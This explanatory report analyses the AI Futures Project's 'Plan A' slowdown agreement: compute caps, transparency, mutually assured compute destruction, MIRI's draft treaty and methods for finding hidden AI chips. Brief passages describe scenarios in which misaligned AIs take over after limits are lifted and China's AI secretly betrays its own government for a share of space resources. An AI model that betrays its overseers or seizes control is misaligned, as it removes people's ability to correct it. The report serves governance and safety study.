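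Governments eventually restrict economic growth as well. If America's economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years, and the countries would race to build factories instead of AIs. To prevent this, governments limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping computing power and robots and letting companies trade permits.

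In 2035, AIs match the top human experts in every field and the limit stops rising. People keep these AIs in secured data centres, where humans and other AIs monitor them. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't finish this work in a decade, but a billion trustworthy AIs thinking 100 times as fast might finish it in a few years.

The agreement has no fixed end date. In the story, the conditions for moving on happen to be met in 2040. Governments first have to be very confident that the expert-level AIs are aligned. They then give those AIs the final say over a few things that could cause a catastrophe, such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making ordinary policy. A president could still change taxes, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles to help him stage a coup. Moving on to superintelligence is harder, because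 it requires an alignment method that also works on minds much smarter than any that people have tested. Alexander says this step comes soon after the handover only to keep the story moving, and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed it.

These conditions are sensible, but "very confident" is not a measurable standard. Two governments that disagreed about continual learning in 2031 could easily disagree about whether it has been met, with much more at stake.

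### Four principles and four reasons to race

Kokotajlo sums up the agreement in four principles: buy time, make research totally transparent, diffuse AI broadly and make progress reversible. Each deals with a different reason for a country or company to race.

To gain time, a slowdown agreement would have to ban intelligence explosions. In a race, a company that is six months ahead when its AIs start improving themselves might become impossible to catch. Without an explosion, a six-month lead is little more than a commercial advantage, so companies would gain less by being first and have less to fear from being second.

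Transparency addresses the fear of what a rival is hiding. Data centres that serve customers stay private, but those that train models publish logs of their activity in real time. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes making public almost everything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs.

Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He disagreed, because a company audited once a month can do what it likes between visits. It could also disguise the training of a superintelligence as harmless alignment research, and only an expert would recognise the disguise. A rival company has such experts and a good reason to complain. Kokotajlo thinks total transparency is probably the part of Plan A least likely to happen.

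Broad diffusion means that several companies in several countries reach the same level, so nobody has to fear that one of them will own all the best AIs. This mostly follows from slow progress and published research. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to automate their own jobs last, and he complains that they are automating those first.

Reversibility deals with a danger that the agreement itself creates. If the race restarted after years of building data centres, it would go faster. In Kokotajlo's example, a world that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. A country could be tempted to leave the agreement once it had built enough, or could fear that its rival was about to leave. Plan A therefore arranges for chips built since the signing to be destroyed if the agreement fails.

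If Plan A failed, however, the United States could restore the old balance of computing power but not of knowledge. Forethought points out that China would leave the agreement with the best algorithms and probably the best chip technology, neither of which it has today.

### Why the authors prefer bigger training runs

After 2030, the Consortium tries to get most of the improvement in AI from larger training runs instead of new algorithms. This makes progress easier to reverse and gives covert projects less to copy.

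He suspects that much of the danger comes from changes in how AIs work. A larger model of a familiar design is only slightly riskier than a smaller one, while a new design may break the methods that kept the old one under control. He also expects safer models to need more computing power. A model that reasons in readable English might need ten times as much as one that reasons in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. If the world's computing power grows tenfold in a year or two, companies can use the increase to run the readable model, but if it doesn't grow, choosing that model slows them down by a factor of ten.

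Forethought agrees that this is a big advantage but compares the new data centres to dry tinder piled up in a city threatened by fire. By its reading of the AI Futures Project's figures, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast if it began in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it began in 2040.

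| When the agreement fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

A country that broke the agreement could also start using all the algorithms the Consortium had banned, since their inventors had to publish them.

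How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, Plan A could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

Forethought leans towards restricting chips first and letting algorithms advance slowly, much like the Plan A\* proposal. Its best argument is that only this choice is easy to reverse. Governments that restrict chips first can build more data centres if they find that new algorithms are too dangerous, whereas governments that build data centres first and find that they can't control them have to persuade the owners to demolish them. Kokotajlo calls this approach a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very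 happy with it.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to keep America and China from using their new data centres if the agreement fails. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese troops, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of American troops. If the agreement failed, each country could send troops to seize the other's data centres, but Kokotajlo expects the people inside to destroy their chips before the troops arrived. Each country's chips could also be designed to stop working unless they keep receiving codes from the other country. Kokotajlo suggests doing both, because some politicians distrust technical devices and others would hate to build in Mongolia.

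The locations are meant to make destroying the data centres less bloody. If China had to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, it could easily start a world war. The deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe assumes that data centres are already easy to sabotage, whereas Plan A deliberately makes them vulnerable by treaty.

Kokotajlo wants a country that starts the destruction to lose its own data centres too, because otherwise a government might threaten destruction over a dispute as small as a tariff. He expects governments to use it only against something they fear more than that loss, and to settle smaller disputes with ordinary diplomatic pressure.

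For the threat to work, a country has to detect a violation quickly, destroy the chips quickly and be willing to do so. Forethought doubts all three. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a few days of arguing over an inspector's report could be too long. The cheating country might have disabled the codes, sent soldiers to defend its data centres and copied its best model elsewhere. A third power makes this harder. If Europe catches up, some of its data centres would probably be within America's reach and others within China's, so America would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

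Forethought worries most that a country would be unwilling to destroy a cheating rival's chips. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace in nuclear deterrence by stopping countries from attacking, but under Plan A it could stop a country from destroying the chips, and the rival would then get its superintelligence. The attack would also have to go far beyond data centres, because the rival could quickly rebuild unless the attacker destroyed its chip factories and robots too. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy.

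Under the payoffs used earlier to compare racing with a deal, China would hesitate more than America to destroy the chips if the other country cheated. The race before the agreement was worth 56 points to America and 28 to China. Suppose one country cheats and gets so far ahead that the other has only a 10 per cent chance of winning if it tries to catch up. With the same 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, trying to catch up is worth 0.7 × 28, or about 20 points, to either country. Destroying the chips brings back the old race, minus the economic damage. America would therefore accept up to 36 points of damage to stop China, but China would accept only about 8 to stop America.

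Forethought's figures support this. In 2040, China has a little over half as much computing power as America, but it would have only a tenth as much if both lost their new chips and had to rely on old ones kept in storage. The threat would therefore be a much stronger deterrent to cheating for China than for America. The dry tinder itself partly offsets this, since a faster race should be more dangerous. If the risk of catastrophe in the new race were 60 per cent, catching up would be worth only 11 points and China would accept 17 points of damage.

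Kokotajlo accepts that governments might lose their nerve. He imagines a new American president who likes AI, and companies that say they have found a safe way to superintelligence. Other countries aren't convinced, but they aren't scared enough to wreck the world economy, so they let America go ahead and hope for the best. He thinks this would still be much better than today's race, partly because the world would have had several more years to study the problem. His other reason is that the risk would have to look fairly low for nobody to act, though this is reassuring only if the risk is as low as it looks.

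*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a blogger's critical response to the AI Futures Project, raises the opposite worry, that someone might destroy the chips for a bad reason. If China's economy came to depend less on AI than America's, China could gain by wrecking both countries' data centres. An unstable president might do it on impulse. The evidence of an intelligence explosion might also be less clear than a missile launch on radar, because it might come from a panel of experts who disagree with one another.

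The blogger mainly complains that Plan A says a lot about destroying chips and almost nothing about how governments should settle disputes before resorting to that. Treaties normally provide a procedure, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes, but in Plan A the presidents yell at each other over the phone. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that even muddling through with open research would be a significant improvement on the present. He may be right about the improvement, but a government would want to know the procedure before giving a rival the power to damage its economy.

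Forethought suggests removing the hesitation by programming highly reliable AIs to bomb the data centres whenever they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would make the threat more believable, but it would give AIs the most destructive decision in the agreement while people were still trying to find out whether they could trust AIs.

### Two other agreements

The slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* also has a treaty, but superintelligent AIs negotiate it in July 2028, after the race is over. The American AI won't accept a paper treaty and recommends that both countries replace their AIs with new ones built mainly to ensure that everyone keeps the terms. The countries also gradually replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that run only these new AIs, and they need a new supply chain so that neither side can hide anything in the hardware.

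Enforcement then no longer depends on a president's willingness to punish a violation, but people can't check the result. China's AI betrays its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space, and the Chinese leaders who approve the treaty don't know it. The treaty turns out well for Americans only because their AI happens to be aligned. In the race ending, where neither AI is aligned, a similar arrangement ends with almost everyone dead.

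MIRI's draft agreement, from November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and let inspectors monitor them. People could still use existing models, but further training of them would be banned above 10²³ FLOP. Owners of clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move them into monitored facilities.

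The limits fit together reasonably well. At the speed given earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore skip a declaration but would need years to break the ban.

Better algorithms would undermine a fixed limit on training compute. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, then after five years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP does today, which is more than GPT-4 took. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A compute limit is easier to enforce than Plan A's limit on capability, because inspectors can count FLOP without having to judge how capable a model is. But the compute limit stays effective only if the research ban works, and research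 is much harder to monitor than computing power.

Enforcement would begin with pressure such as sanctions and could end in sabotage or military force against a dangerous project, even in a country that hadn't signed. MIRI's researchers say the agreement would end the leading country's technological advantage, hurt industry and financial markets, and might leak sensitive information through inspections. They still prefer it to a race. They think it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge the political will doesn't exist and that progress in AI could make the agreement less effective.

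### Whether to publish the research

One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch thread thinks Plan A restricts the wrong thing. He expects researchers to find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware and, under Plan A, to publish it. He would limit advanced AI research to people with security clearances and make it a serious crime to share the results, as governments do with nuclear weapons research.

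Total transparency gives companies less reason to look for such an algorithm, because they would have to give it to their competitors. The reader answers that most of the important advances in AI came from people who gave them away, as Google did when it published the transformer design that OpenAI and Anthropic later built on. His example shows that openness doesn't stop discoveries, but it doesn't show how many more there would have been if the discoverers could have kept the profits.

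Kokotajlo is open to stricter limits if politicians will support them, but he thinks they would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant pointed out that the reader's proposal would put officials from each country in the other's laboratories. If someone found the efficient algorithm, both governments would know it, and either could run it in secret. The agreement would survive only if each government was too afraid of the algorithm to do so. The reader conceded that he would still expect extinction within three years. He mainly wants to delay the discovery.

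A reply under thezvi's post argues that sudden leaps in algorithms that work with very little computing power have been rare, and that nobody has explained why Plan A would make them more common. That is a fair point about any one year, but the agreement has to last about a decade, and one such leap would be enough to undermine it. At an illustrative 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one leap in ten years is about 18 per cent.

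Forethought suggests that regulators could favour algorithms that work only on very large clusters or on special chips. This would help under either policy, because a small project that learned the method couldn't do much with it. Someone could still discover an efficient algorithm by accident, but the biggest research budgets would be steered away from the search for one.

### How long an agreement can last

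The authors aim for about 2040, rather than 2080, mostly because they expect the agreement to break down, as the nuclear agreements Alexander cites as precedents did. Russia suspended New START, its arms treaty with America, in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. America left the Iran deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

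Neither agreement ended because someone was caught cheating. Politics changed first, which is what Friedman expects to happen to Plan A. Two cases don't prove much, though, and other treaties have lasted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the strongest countries keep their nuclear weapons, while under Plan A the strongest countries would have to restrain themselves.

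The end of New START was also less dangerous than the end of Plan A would be. America and Russia had about as many warheads the day after it expired as the day before, and building more takes years. If Plan A ended in 2033 and nobody destroyed the new chips, the race would resume 25 times as fast.

By one estimate, an agreement has roughly even odds of surviving its first ten years. If the risk stayed the same every year, the agreement would have a 27 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 4 per cent chance of lasting 50. An alignment project that needs 50 years would therefore almost certainly outlast the agreement.

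Alexander gives other reasons to hurry. A covert project using undeclared chips could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university could afford to train a dangerous AI, governments could no longer find everyone doing it. He adds that the longer the world waits, the greater the total risk from dangers that AI might help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

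*AI 2040* predicts that agreements will become more stable once people can reliably detect lies. According to the passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, anyone planning to cheat would need an excuse for refusing to prove that they weren't. This would help against secret cheating, but not against a president who announces that he is leaving the agreement.

The AI Futures Project has played about ten war games that began with America and China already interested in something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average than its other war games, though some still ended badly. In roughly two of them, governments restricted computing power without finding out what people used it for, and so severely that few researchers could work with the AIs. After several years, alignment had barely advanced. Then a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.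 In another game, the AIs were aligned, but the American president used them to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

Ten in-house games can't show that Plan A would work. The two failures do show how a simple limit on computing power could waste the extra time it provides, because researchers who can't train new models can study only the old ones. This is also a problem for MIRI's draft.

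### Acting on a warning

Governments also have to believe the evidence they collect. A comment in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* points out that in Appendix L of *AI 2040*, which is about failure, the evidence of danger appears but the people in charge explain it away. Similarly, in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee reads the researchers' memo about Agent-4 and votes to continue. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls Plan A the best published blueprint but says its weakest part is conduct rather than technology.

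Kokotajlo agrees about the danger, and thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve AIs that they wrongly believe are safe. This could happen at any time, but he worries most about the early years, before regulators have had much practice. He would give them more time and more critics. A company that wants approval for a risky model would face rivals who can read its logs and would profit from proving it wrong. He compares this to a trial with a lawyer on each side.

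The comparison works best when one company does something unusual. If every company relies on the same safety method, none gains by showing that it doesn't work, because regulators would stop them all. Universities and nonprofits could still object, but they would have less money and fewer experts than the companies.

The comment suggests adding a standard of behaviour for the decision-makers, but whoever enforced it could explain the evidence away too. Governments could make this harder by deciding in advance which findings must stop a project, so that an official who wanted to continue would have to break a rule openly. Under MIRI's limit on training, for example, an inspector has to show only that a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, not that the model is dangerous. A president could still refuse to act but couldn't claim that the evidence was unclear.

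Plan A can't avoid such judgements entirely, because it eventually lets companies build superintelligence, and somebody has to decide when that is safe. Kokotajlo advises anyone who is seriously afraid that regulators will get it wrong to support Plan S.

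## Counting chips and finding hidden ones

An agreement to limit AI training covers only the chips that governments know about. In Plan A, the United States and China therefore spend much of 2029 locating the world's AI chips, and they find nearly all of them. The rest could supply a covert AI project, so the agreement can safely last only until such a project could become dangerous.

### Following chips from the factory

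The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. Few companies supply it. Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, can manufacture them. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten explains, the two governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to make sure they did.

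A chip count can leave out ordinary devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody has one in a laptop. Someone could wire hundreds of weaker chips together instead, but the chips would spend so much time waiting for data that they would do far less work than their combined speed suggests.

The chips that governments count leave records with everyone who handles them. Suppose a factory reports making 1,000,000 chips in a year, the designer reports selling 980,000, and data-centre owners report buying 965,000. The 20,000 unsold chips may be faulty, but the 15,000 that were sold and that no owner reports buying need an explanation, such as a dealer who resold them and kept no records. An owner who wants to hide chips has to persuade the seller to falsify its books too, and a seller in another country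 has little reason to help.

This check is much weaker when SMIC makes chips for Huawei and Huawei sells them to Chinese owners, because one government could order all three to report the same false number. Inspectors in the factory can count new chips but not those that left before inspections began. Still, a large diversion of Huawei's chips would be hard to hide. Each Huawei 910C counts as 0.4 H100-equivalents, so a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 1.25 million of them, well over half of the two million that *AI 2027* projects.

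China may also stop depending on foreign chipmaking machines. A reader in the AI Futures Project's launch thread cited a Reuters report that former ASML engineers in China had finished a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips. The prototype hadn't yet produced a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028. If China meets the target, inspectors in 2029 might have to look for secret factories as well as secret data centres.

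### The count in Plan A

According to Hamamoto, the count starts with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. These companies declare their chips publicly, and their suppliers declare the sales. Analysts in many countries compare the lists while each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Within a year, the governments have accounted for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001 per cent of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $18 million.

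If 2,800 is 0.001 per cent of the total, the world has 280 million H100-equivalents by then, compared with about 200 million at the start of 2029. The number of chips keeps growing while the governments count them, which is one reason to put inspectors in the factories early.

About 1 per cent of the computing power sold can't be traced to a final location. Smugglers who kept no customer records account for much of it, and some of the chips are out of service. Analysts later use satellite images to identify data centres that hold half of the missing computing power. For the remaining 0.5 per cent, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

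Researchers already search for data centres in this way. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* (2026) describes how Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses satellite images, building permits and other local documents to map American data centres, along with their owners, costs and power use. Permits would help much less if a government were hiding its own data centre, because analysts would have only the images and whatever else they could collect from abroad.

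Amnesty works best on people who are hiding chips for money. A company that bought smuggled chips to run a chatbot has a strong reason to take the cash, because the chips lose value every year and it can't sell them openly. A government running a covert project has no use for the money, but the project's engineers, electricians and drivers might want it. A reward big enough to let them leave the country could be more useful against a state than the amnesty.

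The threshold also leaves a gap, because a government could divide 500,000 H100-equivalents among about 180 companies, each holding slightly less than 2,800. MIRI's draft agreement lets nobody keep more than 16 outside a monitored facility, so the government would need more than 31,000 hiding places. The lower limit makes hiding chips much harder, but it also requires inspectors to deal with universities and small businesses. Scattered chips are also worse for training because they have to exchange data over long distances, so a government that used the gap would probably have to bring them together eventually.

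### What "1 per cent hidden" means

*AI 2040* and its explainers give several percentages for this count. Most of them measure different things, though they can look like competing estimates of one number.

| Figure | What it measures | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | Existing chips that the two countries can track down, according to Scott Alexander | During the count |
| About 1% | Computing power sold that nobody can trace to a final location | 2029 |
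| About 0.5% | What is still missing after the satellite search | After the first count |
| No more than about 1% | What each country thinks the other could be hiding | End of 2029 |
| 99% | Share of the world's AI computing power covered by Plan S's moratorium | End of 2030 |

The amount of untraced chips could be larger or smaller than the amount of hidden ones. It could be larger because some untraced chips were thrown away and are harmless. It could be smaller because chips that a factory never recorded are missing from the sales figures, so they can be hidden without counting towards the untraced 1 per cent. Alexander's figure leaves 1.5 per cent, which is a little more pessimistic than the main text, and Hamamoto recommends citing the two separately.

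The size of the 1 per cent limit also depends on whose chips are counted. One per cent of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents is 2 million. If China owned 12 per cent of the total, as it does in *AI 2027* in mid-2026, it would have 24 million, and 1 per cent of those would be 240,000. The modelled covert project has 500,000, which is 0.25 per cent of the world's computing power but about 2 per cent of China's. Astral Codex Ten applies its 98.5 per cent to China's own chips. If the main text also means China's chips, the modelled project exceeds the limit and is a somewhat pessimistic case. If it means the world's chips, China could hide four times as many as the model assumes without exceeding the limit.

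### A covert project with 500,000 chips

In one branch of *AI 2040*, China runs a covert project under a hydroelectric dam. The project's AI seems to match the top human experts in every field only in 2043 and to reach superintelligence in about 2044. A reader in the AI Futures Project's thread was baffled by this slow pace. In Plan D, companies go from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, and the reader asked why the covert project should need more than ten years for the same work, especially when Plan A publishes nearly all the algorithms.

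The reply was that computing power drives progress and the project has very little of it. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research:

- **Used for AI research:** 200 million ÷ 2 = 100 million
- **Covert project's share:** 500,000 ÷ 100 million = 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200

Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so having 1/200 of the computing power would make the project less than 200 times slower. Forethought reads the authors' figures as implying that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Since 200 is about 10^2.3, the project would take 5^2.3, or about 41, years to do one year of work.

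The paper's more detailed model gives about 14 years rather than 41. One possible reason for the difference is that better algorithms let the project do more with the same chips. To include this in a rough calculation, suppose better algorithms double what a chip can do every *d* years and the project can copy every improvement. After *t* years, the project works at (2^(t/d) ÷ 200)^0.7 times the speed of the companies in Plan D. The middle column below adds up this speed over time to show how many years the project needs to do one year of Plan D's work. The last column does the same for 3 million hidden H100-equivalents, 1.5 per cent of the world's total.

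| Algorithms double what a chip can do | With 500,000 hidden | With 3 million hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41 years | 12 years |
| Every four years | 15 years | 7 years |
| Every two years | 10 years | 5.5 years |
| Every year | 6 years | 4 years |

A doubling every four years gives a date close to the authors' 2044, though this doesn't show that they assumed that rate. How the date changes with the rate is more informative. If algorithmic progress continued at one doubling a year and all of it leaked, a project that started in 2030 would finish in 2036. A reader who thinks regulators could at most halve the rate of progress would expect the project to finish in about 2040, just as Plan A allows its declared projects to move on. This is one reason the authors prefer bigger data centres to better algorithms.

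A sudden leap would be worse, because the project could finish in less than two years if somebody published an algorithm that made every chip 100 times as productive. Better hardware would also help small projects. Another reader in the AI Futures Project's thread estimated that hardware and software each improve by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At those rates, the cost of building a given system could fall from $1 billion to between $1 million and $10 million during a five-year pause. Both amounts are below the $18 million at which Plan A's first count requires a company's chips to be accounted for.

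The ratio of 1 to 200 may also make the project look weaker than it is, because it compares the project with the whole industry, and the leading company in Plan D would have only part of the industry's chips. If that company had a fifth of the 100 million, the ratio would be 1 to 40. The project would then take about 13 years if algorithms didn't improve, or eight if their efficiency doubled every four years.

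Chip wear, by contrast, makes a covert project harder. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry expected hidden chips to last about five years. If he is right and the project can't replace them, the smaller project doesn't finish in any row of the table, and the larger one finishes only in the last row. A government planning a covert project would therefore want a secret source of new chips as well as a secret stock, which would give inspectors more to find.

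The AI Futures Project thinks governments would very likely find a covert project of this size anyway. It also expects them to have reliable lie detectors, and ways to monitor AI without exposing private data, well before 2040, so that by then they could be very confident there was no covert project. Its calculation for 2044 is therefore a worst case in which both expectations turn out to be wrong. In that case, the agreement can't simply wait for alignment to be solved, because extending the pause to 2050 would increase the danger from hidden AIs even as it reduced the danger from declared ones.

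### Why an absence is harder to prove

Inspectors can confirm declared chips without looking at all of them. If China gives them a list of 24 million serial numbers, they can pick 300 at random and ask to see those chips. If 1 per cent of the chips on the list were missing, the chance that all 300 turned up would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A few thousand checks would catch a much smaller fraud.

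Inspectors have no list of undeclared chips to pick from. Finding one secret data centre proves that a country lied, but inspectors can find nothing in a thousand warehouses and still not prove that it told the truth, because the chips may be in the next one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, includes this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main challenges of checking AI agreements.

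The report also lists a tradeoff between transparency and security. This tradeoff and the difficulty of finding hidden chips make each other worse. To prove it has no hidden chips, an honest country has to let inspectors search anywhere chips might be, including military bases and intelligence agencies. If it refuses, it looks the same as a country that is hiding chips. China could have ordinary reasons for keeping Americans out of a missile base, but the Americans would still have to judge whether there were chips inside.

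*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into three groups by what they require from the country under suspicion. National technical means, such as studying satellite images, intercepting messages or recruiting an informant, work without that country's cooperation. Access-dependent methods require it to admit inspectors. Hardware-dependent methods require an agreement about the chips themselves, such as a requirement that they be able to report their location.

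*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to keep track of declared chips. Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, chips could prove their location remotely. In one version, a chip signs a reply to a message from a server whose location is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take two milliseconds in total, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server.

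Neither method finds undeclared chips, because they have no cameras above them and nobody is sending them messages. Both methods help indirectly by making it hard to move declared chips into a covert project after the count. The AI Futures Project, in its reply to the baffled reader, similarly distinguishes between detecting a project while it is diverting chips and detecting it afterwards. If a country hid chips before the count, governments have to rely mostly on intelligence and on searches the country permits.

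Intelligence agencies can look for hidden chips by their electricity use. An H100, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 500,000 of them would need about 700 megawatts. About 200,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips provide the same computing power and, at roughly 2 kilowatts each, would need about 400 megawatts. Either amount would stand out in an empty desert but might not under a large dam, since the Three Gorges Dam can generate 22,500 megawatts and has plenty of water for cooling.

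Finding nothing should make a government more confident that a rival has no covert project, but how much more depends on whether its search methods fail for the same reasons. Suppose America thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China has a covert project, and its satellites would find such a project 80 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. If informants would also find 80 per cent of projects, independently of the satellites, and they report nothing either, it falls below 2 per cent. But a second method that looks for heat or power lines might miss the same projects as the satellites, because those projects are under a dam. The chance would then stay at about 8 per cent however many such methods America added.

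Under the payoffs used earlier to compare racing with a deal, China should start a covert project only if its chance of getting caught is below about 3.5 per cent. A search that finds a covert project 80 per cent of the time would easily deter it. Deterring a covert project is therefore much easier than proving that there isn't one, though a nervous American president may want that proof.

### How well anyone knows China's total

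Outsiders can't yet count chips to within 1 per cent, even in America. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power five leading American developers use. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from cloud companies. One decision about how to classify chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could change the estimates for the companies involved by 10 to 25 per cent. Plan A avoids part of this difficulty because its first step is to find out who has the chips rather than who uses them, and its inspectors would have company records that Epoch AI lacks.

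China's official figures are harder to interpret. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that a national programme aimed to raise China's computing capacity to 300 exaFLOPS, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, in 2025. The target is for 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than AI training usually needs. An H100 performs about 67 trillion such operations per second, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. Using the H100's speed at the lower precision typical of AI training, 10¹⁵ operations per second, would wrongly give 300,000. Neither number is a count of China's AI chips, because national capacity can include ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers.

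The number of data centres also makes inspection difficult. Hanso writes that in 2023 China had 633 large or very large data centres, 60 "intelligent computing centres" and 14 national supercomputing centres. Inspectors would have had to visit more than 700 sites, as well as search for secret ones.

American policy affects how many of China's chips leave a record. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) argues that the decision to sell China H200s, a more capable relative of the H100, helps Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep China behind, but the sales would also help someone counting chips in 2029, because Nvidia knows who bought the H200s.

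Nobody keeps such records for smuggled chips. The federal charges that Anthropic cites involve servers worth $2.5 billion. If all that money had been spent on H100s at $40,000 each, it would have bought about 62,000, an eighth of what the modelled covert project has. One case can't show how much smuggling there is, but this one suggests that a few networks of that size could supply a covert project. Another source is direct manufacture. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Chinese companies have had cutting-edge chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, made for them, sometimes in violation of American rules.

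Counting chips in H100-equivalents can understate how useful they are for inference, which means running finished models. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has much less raw processing power than the H100, yet the same IFP analysis says it runs finished models 20 per cent faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines an H100-equivalent by processing power and warns that this suits training best. For inference by AI research agents, it uses memory bandwidth instead, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. A covert project would need a lot of inference, because its AIs would do most of the research. A stock of H20s could therefore be very useful to it even if it looked small in the count.

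The governments' job would be easier if they began before 2029. In 2025, *AI 2027* forecast that the world's AI computing power would multiply by 2.25 each year, growing from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million in about three years. Another year at that rate gives 225 million, close to the 200 million in *AI 2040*. If the total reaches 200 million at the same rate, only about 40 million would exist at the start of 2027, so manufacturers have yet to make roughly four fifths of the computing power that inspectors would have to find.

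In September 2026, the AI Futures Project published a summary for policymakers that recommends tracking computing power now and enforcing the existing export controls, according to Hamamoto. If a register opened in January 2027, it could record most of the chips in Plan A's count as they left the factory. A covert project could still use the 40 million older chips, and it would need little more than 1 per cent of them. But those chips would be at least two years old when the agreement began, and many would wear out in the early 2030s.

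## Checking what data centres compute

A register of chips shows who owns the world's AI computing power, but not what the owners do with it. After the pause in Plan A, converted data centres may run finished models for customers but may not train new ones. An inspector can't tell whether a site is training models by walking through the building, because the chips do much the same arithmetic in both cases. She could find out by reading the code, the weights and the customers' messages, but then she could also steal the model. She therefore needs a way to check for training without seeing that material.

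Inspectors have to plan for a hostile government that gets every company in the country to help it cheat, and data centre owners have to plan for inspectors who are spying for an equally hostile government.

### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, working paper, July 2025) divides the job into four questions. Did the declared models and answers come from the computations the owner describes? Do the models have the properties that the rules require? Do the declarations cover everything that the known data centres did? Are there undeclared data centres? The paper then describes six layers of checking that could help answer all four.

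| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they ran, for confidential analysis | Both sides have to trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices outside the chips intercept the data passing between them and compare it with the declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure things like power use, while trusted machines repeat part of the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved, and both sides need trusted machines |
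| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think any one layer could verify compliance if governments built it fully, and that using several would guard against the failure of any one. Their scheme is for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would not apply to universities and small companies. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. They expect that owners could get round the other three until engineers have made substantial progress.

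The layers may also be less independent than the table suggests. Taps and sensors both need guards, cameras and seals to stop the owner from moving a cable, so a corrupt team of guards could defeat both at once.

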